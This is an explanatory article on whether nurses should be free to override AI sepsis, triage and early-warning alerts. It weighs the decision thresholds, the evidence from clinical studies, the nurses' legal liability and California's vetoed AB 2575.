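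Melissa Beebe objected at UC Davis that leukaemia explained her patient's alert. If the white-cell count was the only reason for the alert, discounting it would return the patient to the ward's starting risk of 4%. That is still twice the threshold, and leukaemia patients are more prone to infection than most. A needle is also riskier for someone with a weak immune system. If the draw were three times as harmful as usual, the threshold would rise to nearly 6%, and skipping it could be right. But a weak immune system also makes untreated sepsis more dangerous, which raises B and lowers the threshold again. Beebe may have seen enough at the bedside to be far surer that her patient didn't have sepsis. Based on the leukaemia alone, though, the blood test was probably the better choice, even though it came back negative.

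The answer depends on the task. Suppose a large volume of fluid would harm a dialysis patient without sepsis as much as it would help one with sepsis. The threshold for giving it is then 50%, and an alert that is right 24% of the time is well below that. For Adam Hart's patient, the fluid might have done harm even if she was septic. In that case B is negative, and no degree of confidence in the alert would justify giving the fluid.

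Antibiotics fall somewhere between the two. International sepsis guidelines allow time for a rapid investigation when sepsis is "possible" rather than "probable" and the patient isn't in shock. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* counts sepsis as probable when the chance is at least 50%. By that standard, a typical alert on the illustrative ward justifies a rapid investigation but not yet immediate antibiotics.

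### Counting a ward's overrides

A hospital setting a policy on overrides has to consider them all together. Suppose nurses on the ward override 60% of the 96 false alerts and 5% of the 30 true ones. They spare patients 57.6 needless work-ups and miss 1.5 cases of sepsis, so 97% of their overrides are right. That is about 38 needless work-ups avoided for each missed case, so allowing overrides benefits patients overall only if a missed case does less harm than 38 needless work-ups.

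If missing a case of sepsis is as bad as doing 50 work-ups, letting nurses override the tool leaves the ward worse off. The harm from overriding is equivalent to 75 work-ups, and the benefit is equivalent to only 57.6. The decision rule leads to the same conclusion, since 2.5% of the overridden patients have sepsis, which is above the 2% threshold.

The result depends heavily on how often nurses dismiss true alerts. If they overrode 75% of the false alerts instead of 60%, the break-even figure would rise to 48 work-ups, which is still too low. If they still overrode 60% of the false alerts but only 3.5% of the true ones instead of 5%, it would rise to 55, and the policy would do more good than harm. Training nurses to recognise sepsis with subtle signs may therefore help more than encouraging them to reject more false alarms.

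The sum leaves out several things that favour the nurses. It counts an overridden case as a complete miss, but a nurse who rechecks the patient may only delay treatment. If the delay does half the harm of a complete miss, the break-even figure doubles to about 77. The sum also excludes septic patients who trigger no alert. If nurses escalated two of those ten patients, that would make up for the 1.5 they missed.

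It also uses an average burden for the response, which hides the few patients for whom the response is dangerous. If one of the spared patients was like Hart's patient, and the response would have done as much harm as a missed case, the benefit would equal about 107 avoided work-ups, against a loss equal to 75. Needless work-ups can also lead to needless antibiotics, and they take a nurse away from other patients.

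Some false alerts are still useful, which counts against overriding them. Reviewers in San Diego found reason to suspect infection in 31 of 50 false alerts. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) argues that when departing from the tool means extra documentation, following it can come to seem safer than using one's own judgment. Such paperwork reduces the number of overrides, but it has no obvious tendency to prevent the bad ones in particular. It may mostly prevent overrides on busy shifts.

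### What staff did with two live sepsis alerts

Nurses in San Diego could answer a COMPOSER alert by saying that they would notify a physician, that the patient was already being treated, or that they suspected no infection. Only the last answer is a disagreement with the alert. Nurses said they would notify a physician for about 55% of alerts and gave no answer to 6%. The remaining 39% includes patients already being treated, so nurses disagreed with fewer than 39% of alerts.

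Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 septic patients from the 23 months before the alert with 1,152 from the five months after it. Deaths in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. The researchers estimate a larger benefit, of 1.9 percentage points or 22 lives, because their statistical model forecast that deaths would have risen to 11.4% without the alert. The model accounted for season, patient numbers and how ill the patients were, and the forecast may be right, but more than half of the estimated benefit depends on it rather than on the observed fall in deaths. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

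Time to treatment varied widely with the nurses' answers. For a typical 80-year-old man with sepsis, the expected time from triage to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse promised to notify a physician and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. The gap is a reason to worry about mistaken overrides, but it doesn't measure the harm they did, because nurses probably saw no infection in the patients whose sepsis was hardest to recognise, and physicians would have been slow to treat those patients anyway.

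The study can't separate the software's effect from the staff's response, because every patient treated after the launch had both. Nurses also received training and regular feedback around the launch, which may have made them more alert to sepsis in general. Boussina and colleagues did not measure effects on patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics, so their study gives an estimate of B but not of C.

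TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis alert, provides much better data on disagreement. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) followed 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals from April 2018 to March 2020. TREWS flagged 31,591 of them, including 82% of those with sepsis. A physician or an advanced practice provider, such as a nurse practitioner, could confirm that the patient had sepsis, dismiss the alert or pause it until more information arrived. Bedside nurses had their own assessment section on the TREWS page but couldn't place orders there.

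These clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of the ones they evaluated. The researchers afterwards applied a definition of sepsis to determine which alerts were true. Based on the published counts, clinicians declined to confirm about 75% of the false alerts and 29% of the true ones. The table applies those rates to the illustrative ward, alongside the assumed rates and the rates from the experiment with written cases, in which most of the subjects were nurses.

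| Source of the rates | False alerts overridden (of 96) | True alerts overridden (of 30) | Work-ups spared per case missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 57.6 | 1.5 | 38 |
| Written cases | 48 | 4.8 | 10 |
| TREWS in live use | 72 | 8.8 | 8 |

At the TREWS rates, letting clinicians override alerts freely is better only if missing a case does less harm than about eight work-ups. Few people would consider missed sepsis that minor if the work-up is a blood test. But this comparison makes the Johns Hopkins clinicians' overrides look more harmful than they were, because clinicians could still treat a patient after declining to confirm the alert. Clinicians answered alerts within three hours for 2,463 septic patients who later received a full course of antibiotics, and they had dismissed the alerts for 712 of them. Those 712 may have been treated later than they should have been. When clinicians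 confirmed an alert within three hours, the first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours sooner than when they dismissed it or didn't evaluate it in time.

Clinicians more often dismissed true sepsis alerts for patients who were younger, lacked the usual symptoms, or were severely ill in ways that could have another explanation. Those mistakes are easy to understand, but clinicians also dismissed more true alerts in the evening and overnight, even after Henry and colleagues adjusted for how the patients presented. The researchers suggest that dismissing an alert may have seemed quicker than completing the page when the unit was busy.

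A companion study of 6,877 patients with sepsis found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, notes that the clinicians' responses were not randomised, so other differences between the patients could explain part of the gap. This is plausible because clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients with several serious problems at once, who were probably also more likely to die whatever anyone did. The comparison provides evidence about prompt agreement with TREWS, but little evidence about how the same patients would have fared without it.

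### Which overrides tend to be right

Whether an override is right depends a good deal on the kind of alert. Research on prescribing alerts has generally found that physicians are usually right to override warnings about a recorded allergy to a drug the patient has since tolerated, but much less often right to override advice to lower a dose because of poor kidney function. A physician can check the allergy by asking the patient, but nobody at the bedside can see a drug slowly building up in the body.

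There is less evidence about nurses. Berkhout, van Barneveld and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 studies of decision support for hospital nurses in *Rage Against the Machine?* and found that nurses frequently overrode recommendations, mainly because the alerts didn't match their own assessment of the patient. In intensive care, this was partly because many systems use fixed rules that can't keep up when a patient's condition changes quickly. This explains why nurses disagreed with the tools, but doesn't show whether the nurses or the tools were right.

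Infusion pump alerts show a similar contrast. Nurses often override soft-limit warnings to give planned dose increases, but most of the hard stops that reviewers examined in Cincinnati flagged real discrepancies. Using the same override button for both would make either planned increases too hard to give or real discrepancies too easy to dismiss.

Sepsis alerts are harder to judge because clinicians may not agree on whether a patient had sepsis until days later, if ever. The TREWS researchers decided afterwards who had been septic, using records of organ damage and antibiotics, so a physician who started antibiotics because of an alert made the patient more likely to count as a case. A review of overrides should therefore consider what the nurse could have known at the time as well as the eventual diagnosis.

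### Trials that randomised the tool

The best evidence that an early-warning tool saves lives comes from CONCERN, which doesn't require staff to act on its score. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 units at four US hospitals either to see the score or to continue as usual. On the 37 units that saw the score, nurses, physicians and other prescribers had a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name and could click on it for details. The hospitals' policies on when to call for help stayed the same on all 74 units. The results appeared in Nature Medicine in April 2025, according to Columbia University.

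The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays. Death was the first serious event for 181 patients on the units with the score (0.5%) and for 265 on the units without it (1.0%). After adjustment, the risk of death was about 36% lower with the score. Stays averaged 158 hours with the score and 173 without it. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about a quarter with the score, which Rossetti and colleagues interpret as staff moving patients while there was still time to help them.

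The difference in total deaths could be smaller than these figures suggest, because the analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event. It therefore left out patients who went unexpectedly to intensive care and then died there, and unexpected transfers were more common with the score.

Because the researchers randomised the units, they could separate the effect of showing the score from differences between patients or hospitals, but not from the effect of how staff responded to it. The trial's main report doesn't count how often staff disagreed with the score, since nobody has to respond to a passive icon and a nurse who ignores it leaves no record. The trial supports giving nurses and physicians a good score and letting them decide what to do, but it doesn't show that their decisions to disregard it were sound.

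CONCERN is also an odd example of a tool conflicting with a nurse's judgement, because it calculates its score from nurses' own behaviour. Some of its benefit may come from physicians taking a nurse's worry more seriously when it appears as a red icon. Before this work, the support for escalating care because a nurse was concerned was mostly expert opinion.

Sepsis alerts have weaker randomised evidence. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies had measured patient outcomes or care after hospitals introduced a machine-learning alert. Two were the studies of COMPOSER and TREWS, and the third was a cluster-randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand. In that trial, 68% of septic patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard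 care. The review reports better patient outcomes in two of the three studies. COMPOSER and TREWS were both associated with lower mortality, so the randomised trial seems to have sped up treatment without clearly improving survival.

An alert that physicians are free to ignore can save lives, at least in heart care. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, in which software read heart tracings and warned the physician about patients at high risk of dying. The trial met its primary outcome. A nurse could not override the alert, because it went to a physician who already had the authority to act.

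### When triage software suggests the level

In emergency triage, a nurse who rejects the software's suggestion usually assigns a different level immediately, so the hospital can easily record both levels and compare them with what later happened to the patient. Studies of triage software often do not make this comparison.

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York compared nurses' predictions of whether emergency patients would need admission with a model's over two months. The study covered seven hospitals, more than 500 nurses and nearly 50,000 visits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that nurses were correct in 81.6% of visits and the model in 85.4%. Nurses identified 65% of the patients who were later admitted, and the model identified 71%. Adding the nurses'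 predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone.

This seriously challenges the idea that a nurse's opinion always adds something. For the average patient at Mount Sinai, it added nothing the model lacked. But the nurses weren't correcting the model, and the case for overrides concerns exceptional patients. If a nurse knew something decisive about one patient in 500, using it would barely change the average. Admission is also a poor measure of urgency. A patient who needs a bed tonight may be safe to wait an hour, and another may need help within minutes but go home afterwards.

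*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* compares Infermedica's AI-supported system with two established triage scales. The odds of death were 61% lower with the AI-supported system than with the Manchester Triage System. Better sorting alone is unlikely to have such a large effect, so differences between the patients or the hospitals probably account for some of it. A comparison of whole systems also can't show whether patients did better when the nurse followed a suggestion or rejected it.

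TriageGO suggests a triage level, which the nurse can accept or change. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the tool's economics at several US sites. Four of the eight researchers work for Danaher or Radiometer, which belong to the group that owns the product. Even an independent finding that the software saves money wouldn't show whether nurses were right to reject its suggestions. To find out, a hospital would have to look separately at patients whose level the nurse raised and patients whose level the nurse lowered. If the second group often ended up in intensive care, the hospital would have good reason to require a second opinion before anyone lowers a level.

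### The case for binding protocols

A binding protocol makes staff carry out a task after an alert, whatever they think of it. Supporters can argue that this speeds up treatment. Patients at Johns Hopkins got antibiotics sooner when clinicians confirmed alerts promptly. In San Diego, septic patients waited much longer for treatment when their nurses doubted they had an infection. A compulsory blood test would remove the time staff spend deciding whether to begin.

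Binding protocols could also make care more equal. ACEP Now's *data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023) points out that the most common US triage scale relies heavily on the nurse's intuition, leaving room for bias and large differences between nurses. In several of the studies that Berkhout and colleagues reviewed, decision support made nurses' assessments more consistent. The night-time dismissals at Johns Hopkins are the best evidence for binding protocols here, because they suggest that a septic patient's chance of being believed depended on the time of day. But if a tool consistently misses more septic patients in one group, requiring everyone to follow it would make that error harder to correct.

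The third argument is that fewer cases would be missed, since an optional alert can't help if staff don't read it. The data support this as long as the task is a blood test. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians left 29% of evaluated true alerts unconfirmed. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an article from October 2026.

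British hospitals must have a policy for escalating care according to an early warning score, which staff calculate from vital signs. In *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) describe the evidence for electronic versions as limited and inconsistent, mostly because researchers had compared hospitals before and after a change. Eight years later, *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol* still called the evidence for such scores mixed. A national health system can therefore make a score binding, but Britain's experience is not good evidence that doing so saves lives.

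### The case for discretion

The most basic argument for discretion is that some patients are unusual in ways the researchers never tested. The CONCERN trial excluded oncology units, so its impressive result is no guide to a ward like Beebe's. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 13 physicians and seven nurses who used TREWS at a Johns Hopkins hospital. An emergency physician made a related point: "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see." Physicians reported that they relied on their own judgment when they disagreed with the alert, which is how they wanted it to work. However, the dismissal figures suggest that their judgment was wrong more often than they may have realised.

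Nurses' worry deserves particular weight when it points towards more care. According to *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015), nurses often recognise a patient's decline by intuition before routine vital signs reveal it. The researchers reviewed the signs behind that intuition, partly so that hospitals could add "worry" to the official reasons for calling a rapid response team. A hospital can let nurses escalate care freely while restricting when they may dismiss an alert.

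Tools also fail, and a binding protocol applies their errors to every patient. The Epic sepsis model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when researchers used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and in 53% when they used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill reflected clinicians' own suspicion, which showed in their orders, so an alert may repeat what the nurse and physician already think. In an outside test on 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Under the decision rule, such an alert would still justify a cheap blood test. But if every alert required a full work-up, about seven of every eight work-ups would go to patients without sepsis.

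Needless tests and treatment also harm patients, and the evidence about this harm is the thinnest on either side. Boussina and colleagues didn't measure it, and the TREWS results concern patients who had sepsis. Several clinicians in the interviews feared that regulators would use such systems to standardise care even when the clinician disagreed, and that this would lead to over-treatment. They worried most about alerts that arrive before anyone can see symptoms. The TREWS team had responded to that concern by holding back each alert until the patient showed some sign of organ damage, which gave clinicians something to check. A hospital with a binding protocol might drop that delay, because it would no longer need to convince clinicians. If it did, alerts would come earlier and more of them would be wrong.

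The evidence for binding protocols has a gap that matters more than any of these objections, because COMPOSER, TREWS and CONCERN all left staff free to disagree. If those tools did reduce deaths, they did so without compulsion, and it is unclear whether compulsion would have saved more patients or only added needless treatment. The decision rule suggests that the answer depends on the task. A compulsory blood test is easy to defend, unlike a compulsory litre of fluid.

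To test this directly, a hospital system could give every ward the same sepsis alert and randomly assign half of the wards to a protocol that nurses must follow. On the other wards, a nurse could briefly hold a task and recheck the patient. The researchers would record deaths and time to antibiotics, as well as needless antibiotics, fluid overload and repeated blood draws among patients who turned out not to have sepsis. They would analyse held blood tests, antibiotics and fluids separately, since nurses may well be right to hold one and wrong to hold another.

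## Who is punished or blamed after an override

A nurse who delays a blood test for half an hour puts herself at risk as well as the patient. Her manager, her licensing board and the patient's lawyer may later examine the decision, and by then they will know whether the patient had sepsis.

### Four outcomes

The table gives the usual position in the United States for a nurse employed by a hospital, when an alert comes with a protocol.

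| What happened | Employer | Licensing board | Court | Hospital and developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She followed a correct alert | No risk | No risk if she did the task properly | Little risk | Little risk |
| She followed a wrong alert | Little risk, since she obeyed the protocol | A complaint, if a careful nurse would have seen the danger | A negligence claim, if the task did harm | Hospital: claims over her care, the protocol and the choice of tool. Developer: a claim that the product was defective |
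| She overrode a correct alert | Discipline, perhaps dismissal | A complaint about delayed care or acting outside her scope of practice | A negligence claim, with the logged warning as evidence | Hospital: claims over her care, training and staffing. Developer: little risk |
| She overrode a wrong alert | Possible discipline, even though the patient did well | Little risk, unless she exceeded her scope of practice | Little risk, since the override did no harm | Hospital: a retaliation claim, if it punishes her unlawfully. Developer: little risk |

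Following an alert is usually safer for the nurse, whatever its effect on the patient, because it leaves no record of the nurse dismissing a correct warning. If nurses on the illustrative ward rightly override 48 false alerts and wrongly override 3 true ones, the 48 correct overrides will probably go unnoticed. Each of the other 3 leaves a record that the warning was correct, when it appeared and which nurse dismissed it.

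If a nurse relies on an AI tool's low sepsis score and misses a septic patient, she can't easily defend herself by pointing to the score, because her licence makes her responsible for assessing the patient.

A nurse is unlikely to pay damages herself after an override. US hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, and California also requires employers to cover losses employees incur in doing their jobs. Her job and licence are more at risk, because a suspension would fall on her even if her employer paid the damages.

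The hospital may also have been negligent in choosing or running the tool. The California Assembly Committee on Health's *Health care services* (2026) cites a survey that the state's attorney general began in 2022, in which many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased. A hospital that never tested a sepsis alert on its own patients would find it hard to blame a nurse for trusting it.

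Since 1 January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada lost a case after arguing similarly that its customer-service chatbot was a separate legal entity. Defendants in California can still dispute what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how much others were at fault. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* advises companies to keep evidence of human oversight to support such arguments. A log of nurses' responses to alerts would be evidence of this kind, and a developer could also use it to shift blame to a nurse.

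### How mock jurors judge disagreement with AI

Few real verdicts involve a clinician who disagreed with AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases. Most of these experiments are about physicians.

In a 2025 study in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 US adults a case in which a patient sued a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The radiologist's mistake stayed the same, but the AI's role varied. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

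| What the participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI flagged the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist rejected a correct AI warning, the share of participants who sided against the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher for the brain bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when no AI was used. Once participants knew how often the AI raised false alarms, this effect disappeared for the brain bleed, but its fall for the cancer was small enough to be chance. When the AI also missed the problem, it gave the radiologist little protection.

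A nurse who dismissed a true sepsis alert would want the jury to know how often the alerts are false. On the illustrative ward the figure is 76%, which makes her doubt look much more reasonable. But she can show this only if the hospital or the developer has measured the rate and discloses it.

An earlier experiment, published in 2021, suggests that following AI advice can protect a physician, at least when the advice is conventional. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, they did not similarly favour a physician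 who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

A sepsis protocol usually calls for standard care, so a nurse who skips a blood draw resembles the physician who fared badly in that study. The comparison is limited because a real jury hears experts on what a careful nurse would have done, and jurors discuss the case before they vote. Experiments with radiologists can't show whether jurors would forgive a nurse because she had less authority than a physician, or decide that she had no right to depart from the protocol.

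### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who later studied Duke's nurses with Watkins, described a related problem in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having only limited control over it, and this protects the system's reputation.

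One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had acted on what the panel showed them. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors, but Elish points out that automation had left them poorly prepared to take over.

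These case histories show how an operator can be blamed, but not how often it happens. Adam Hart's case shows how the same idea might apply in a hospital. If he had obeyed the charge nurse and started the fluids, and they had filled the patient's lungs, his name would be on the record of the infusion, even though physicians wrote the protocol and the hospital bought the software.

The idea fits this case only in part. Hart had some control, since he could refuse and did. If he had obeyed, his employer would have had little reason to discipline him, and the hospital would probably have paid any damages. His licence would have been at more risk, because a board could have asked why he gave fluids to a patient whose dialysis catheter he had seen.

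A nurse who has an override button but no time to use it can still be blamed for not using it. The hospital can point to the button, the developer can say its product only gave advice, and the nurse can't show what she would have noticed with another ten minutes. Giving nurses a right to override without the other conditions they need to use it, such as time, may therefore make them easier to blame. AB 1979 also carries a little of this risk, if a hospital argues that a nurse was able to use her own judgment and failed to.

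### The RaDonda Vaught case

A Tennessee prosecution shows that a nurse can face severe punishment after using an override that her hospital made available. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, went to an automated medicine cabinet to get the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient. She typed "VE" but didn't find it because the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She then used the override function, searched again and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles needed for breathing. Murphey died the next day.

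Vanderbilt fired Vaught in January 2018. The state nursing authorities at first took no action against her, then reopened the case and revoked her licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and acquitted her of reckless homicide. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Vaught admitted the mistake. She told the nursing board that overrides were part of daily work at the time, and that nurses needed one even for a bag of fluids. A Vanderbilt medication-safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed its cabinet problems some weeks before the death. An investigator testified that the state had found the hospital heavily responsible as well, but prosecutors charged only Vaught. Vanderbilt settled with the family.

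Prosecutors relied more on what Vaught missed after the override than on the override itself. The vial's cap carried a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent, and vecuronium comes as a powder that a nurse must mix with liquid, whereas midazolam is already liquid.

Overriding a sepsis alert differs from what Vaught did, which was to skip a pharmacist's check and give a drug she never meant to give. A nurse who holds off on a blood draw has usually made a deliberate decision, which she can explain, record and reverse half an hour later. Prosecutors would find it much harder to present this decision as gross neglect, unless she ignored an obviously dying patient.

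The case still shows that a nurse can be punished after an override that the system permits. The cabinet allowed Vaught to proceed, and she said her colleagues did the same every day, but she lost her job and her licence and was convicted. In 2024, Kentucky responded to wider concern about such prosecutions with a law that shields health workers from criminal liability for errors in care. The law doesn't cover gross negligence, so a prosecutor there could still try to bring a case like Vaught's.

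### What California's AB 2575 would have changed

California came close to giving nurses specific protection. Assemblymember Liz Ortega introduced Assembly Bill 2575 in February 2026, and the California Nurses Association and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. In its early form it combined four measures:

- a notice telling workers that they may override a tool
- a ban on retaliation against those who override it or rely on it
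- a right to complain to the state labor commissioner
- a bar on one defence that developers and hospitals might use in court

The bill's supporters argued that employers press nurses to defer to software they can't inspect, and that nurses may take the blame when it fails. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Ortega said that most Californians want their nurse, rather than a robot, to make the final decision.

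The notice was part of a longer disclosure about each tool, covering its intended use, risks, training data and performance. In the March version, hospitals had to provide the disclosure whenever a worker used the tool, and also put it in the patient's record. The notice told workers they could override an output if they judged this appropriate for the patient.

By late April, the notice covered only overrides needed to meet the standard of care or comply with the law. That would have helped Hart, who thought the fluids might kill his patient. Melissa Beebe at UC Davis would have benefited less, because a blood draw that turns out to be unnecessary rarely falls below the standard of care.

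The retaliation ban protected workers who used their professional judgment within their scope of practice. An employer could still have disciplined a nurse who cancelled a standing order on her own.

### The bar on a superseding cause

In lawsuits by patients, AB 2575's liability clause would have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that a nurse's failure to override an AI recommendation was a superseding cause, meaning a later act or omission that frees an earlier wrongdoer from liability. Without the clause, a developer whose faulty software recommended a dangerous treatment could argue that it wasn't liable for the patient's injury because the nurse gave the treatment instead of overriding the recommendation.

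If the nurse's failure counts as a superseding cause, the developer owes nothing. Without that defence, the developer could still argue that she shared the fault. Suppose the damages are $1 million and each party pays according to its share. If a jury puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the nurse, the developer owes $600,000. If the developer persuades the jury that the nurse deserves 90% of the blame, it owes $100,000.

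Hospitals had less to lose from the clause than developers did. A hospital is liable for its own nurse's negligence, so blaming her seldom lets it escape liability. The defence may be weak even for developers, since courts usually ask whether the later conduct was foreseeable, and it is highly foreseeable that a nurse will follow an alert her employer told her to follow. The clause would mainly have spared patients from having to argue against this defence.

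No version of the bill's liability clause gave nurses immunity, although a fact sheet from Ortega's office argued that workers should not "be held liable for any AI errors" when they use professional judgment. Under the bill, a patient could still have sued a nurse for following a bad recommendation or rejecting a good one.

### The worry about accountability

The March version protected workers who followed any tool their employer had supplied or approved. Read literally, it could have stopped a hospital from disciplining a nurse who gave a dialysis patient fluids only because an alert called for them. It also protected workers who overrode a tool based on their own view of what was appropriate.

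On 17 April, the policy committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and social workers, discussed whether the bill might shift all professional accountability from employees to their employer. The committee recommended no position (*Health care services*, 2026).

Amendments on 23 April would have barred an employer from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" the worker's override of an AI output or reliance on one. The amended bill also preserved the worker's duty to meet the standard of care, so a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for an override that no careful nurse would have made.

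The word "solely" also gave employers a way around the ban. If a nurse overrides an alert but records her reason late, and the hospital cites the late note in its warning letter, she has to show that the note was a pretext. California's general whistleblower law already sets a standard that is easier for workers to meet. An employee has to show only that a protected act contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then prove that it would have imposed the same punishment anyway.

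### How the bill shrank

Hospitals, physicians' groups, technology companies and Kaiser opposed the bill. They said it was too broad, impossible to implement and would burden even basic medication alerts, and they objected to its liability and labour provisions. The University of California estimated that compliance would cost it about $30 million a year, mostly to get details of every system from vendors, according to the California Assembly (2026) analysis of the April version. Enforcing the retaliation ban was expected to cost the labor commissioner a little over $300,000 a year.

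Lawmakers first cut back the hospitals' duties to provide information. California Legislature's *Health care services* (2026) shows that by 18 June they had deleted the notice about overrides. Instead of disclosing information automatically, hospitals would have had to give a list of their tools, and a summary of how each one worked, to staff who asked. The summary would still have helped a nurse in court, because it included measures of performance. By late August the bill no longer contained the section on information, possibly because of the cost estimate.

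The bill containing the retaliation ban and the liability clause failed in the Senate on 28 August. It needed 21 votes and got 18, with 10 senators against and 12 not voting. Senators then agreed unanimously to reconsider it, as LegiScan's *Health care services* (2026) records, and it later passed with both provisions still in it.

### The veto of 30 September 2026

Governor Newsom's main stated reasons for vetoing AB 2575, according to Holland & Knight, were that the "solely based on" test was impractical and that the labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards. He praised the bill's aims and urged lawmakers to return to the subject.

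The first objection is awkward for the bill's drafters, because they added "solely" when they narrowed the retaliation ban. The second has some force because, once the bill preserved the duty to meet the standard of care, a dispute over discipline could easily depend on whether the override was reasonable. Labour investigators don't normally decide clinical questions, such as whether a leukaemia patient needed a lactate test. But courts decide these questions with the help of expert witnesses, and a new bill could let the commissioner refer these questions to a panel of nurses.

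Neither reason applies to the liability clause. Newsom didn't discuss it in his veto message, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac. He may have disliked the clause or had no view, but a governor can't sign only part of an ordinary bill. Lawmakers could find out whether he objects to the clause by reintroducing it as a separate bill.

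In *Governor Newsom fails Californians by refusing to sign law protecting nurses* (2026), National Nurses United said the veto gave hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses who override unsafe artificial intelligence". This overstates what changed, since a veto leaves existing protections in place. Other union leaders were more pleased, because Newsom had signed seven of the nine AI bills on their list. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that both of the bills he rejected concerned health care. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser and whose hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy, called the package "a big win for us" despite the vetoes.

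### Protections a nurse already has

Under US nursing rules, nurses are generally expected to question an order that looks unsafe. Texas requires nurses to clarify any order they have reason to believe is inaccurate or contraindicated, and to tell the person who gave it if they decide not to carry it out. California's standard of competence includes acting as the patient's advocate and trying to change decisions that are against the patient's interests. These duties apply to an AI alert once it leads to an order or a task. A nurse who relies on them still needs separate protection from punishment by her employer.

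Texas has gone further than most states. A nurse there can invoke a safe harbor process when her employer asks her to do something she believes in good faith would violate her duty to a patient. She has to do so in writing, before the task or when she gets the request. A committee of nurses then reviews the request, normally within 14 days. Meanwhile, the employer can't retaliate against her for invoking the process, and the licensing board can't discipline her for doing what she was asked. New Mexico adopted a similar law in 2019.

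An instruction to follow a sepsis protocol would seem to qualify for safe harbor, since the process depends on the request, regardless of who or what prompted it. But safe harbor mainly protects a nurse who complies under protest. That makes sense for an unsafe staffing assignment, where leaving could mean patients have nobody to care for them. It would have done little for Hart's patient, who would have received the fluids that night, two weeks before a committee gave its opinion.

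A separate Texas provision suits Hart's situation better. It protects a nurse who refuses an act that would break the nursing rules, if she gives that reason at the time. Neither protection applies if the patient sues. Texas has nurses judge whether the request was sound, which is one way to meet Newsom's objection about expertise.

In California, nurses are best protected when they complain. Health facilities may not retaliate against staff who report concerns about the quality of care, and if a facility punishes someone within 120 days of a complaint, the law presumes retaliation unless the facility can show otherwise. If Beebe had written to her managers that the sepsis alert was unreliable for leukaemia patients, the letter would probably have qualified for this protection, though silently skipping the blood draw probably wouldn't have. A nurse who overrides an alert is therefore safer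 if she also reports the problem, preferably in writing and at the time.

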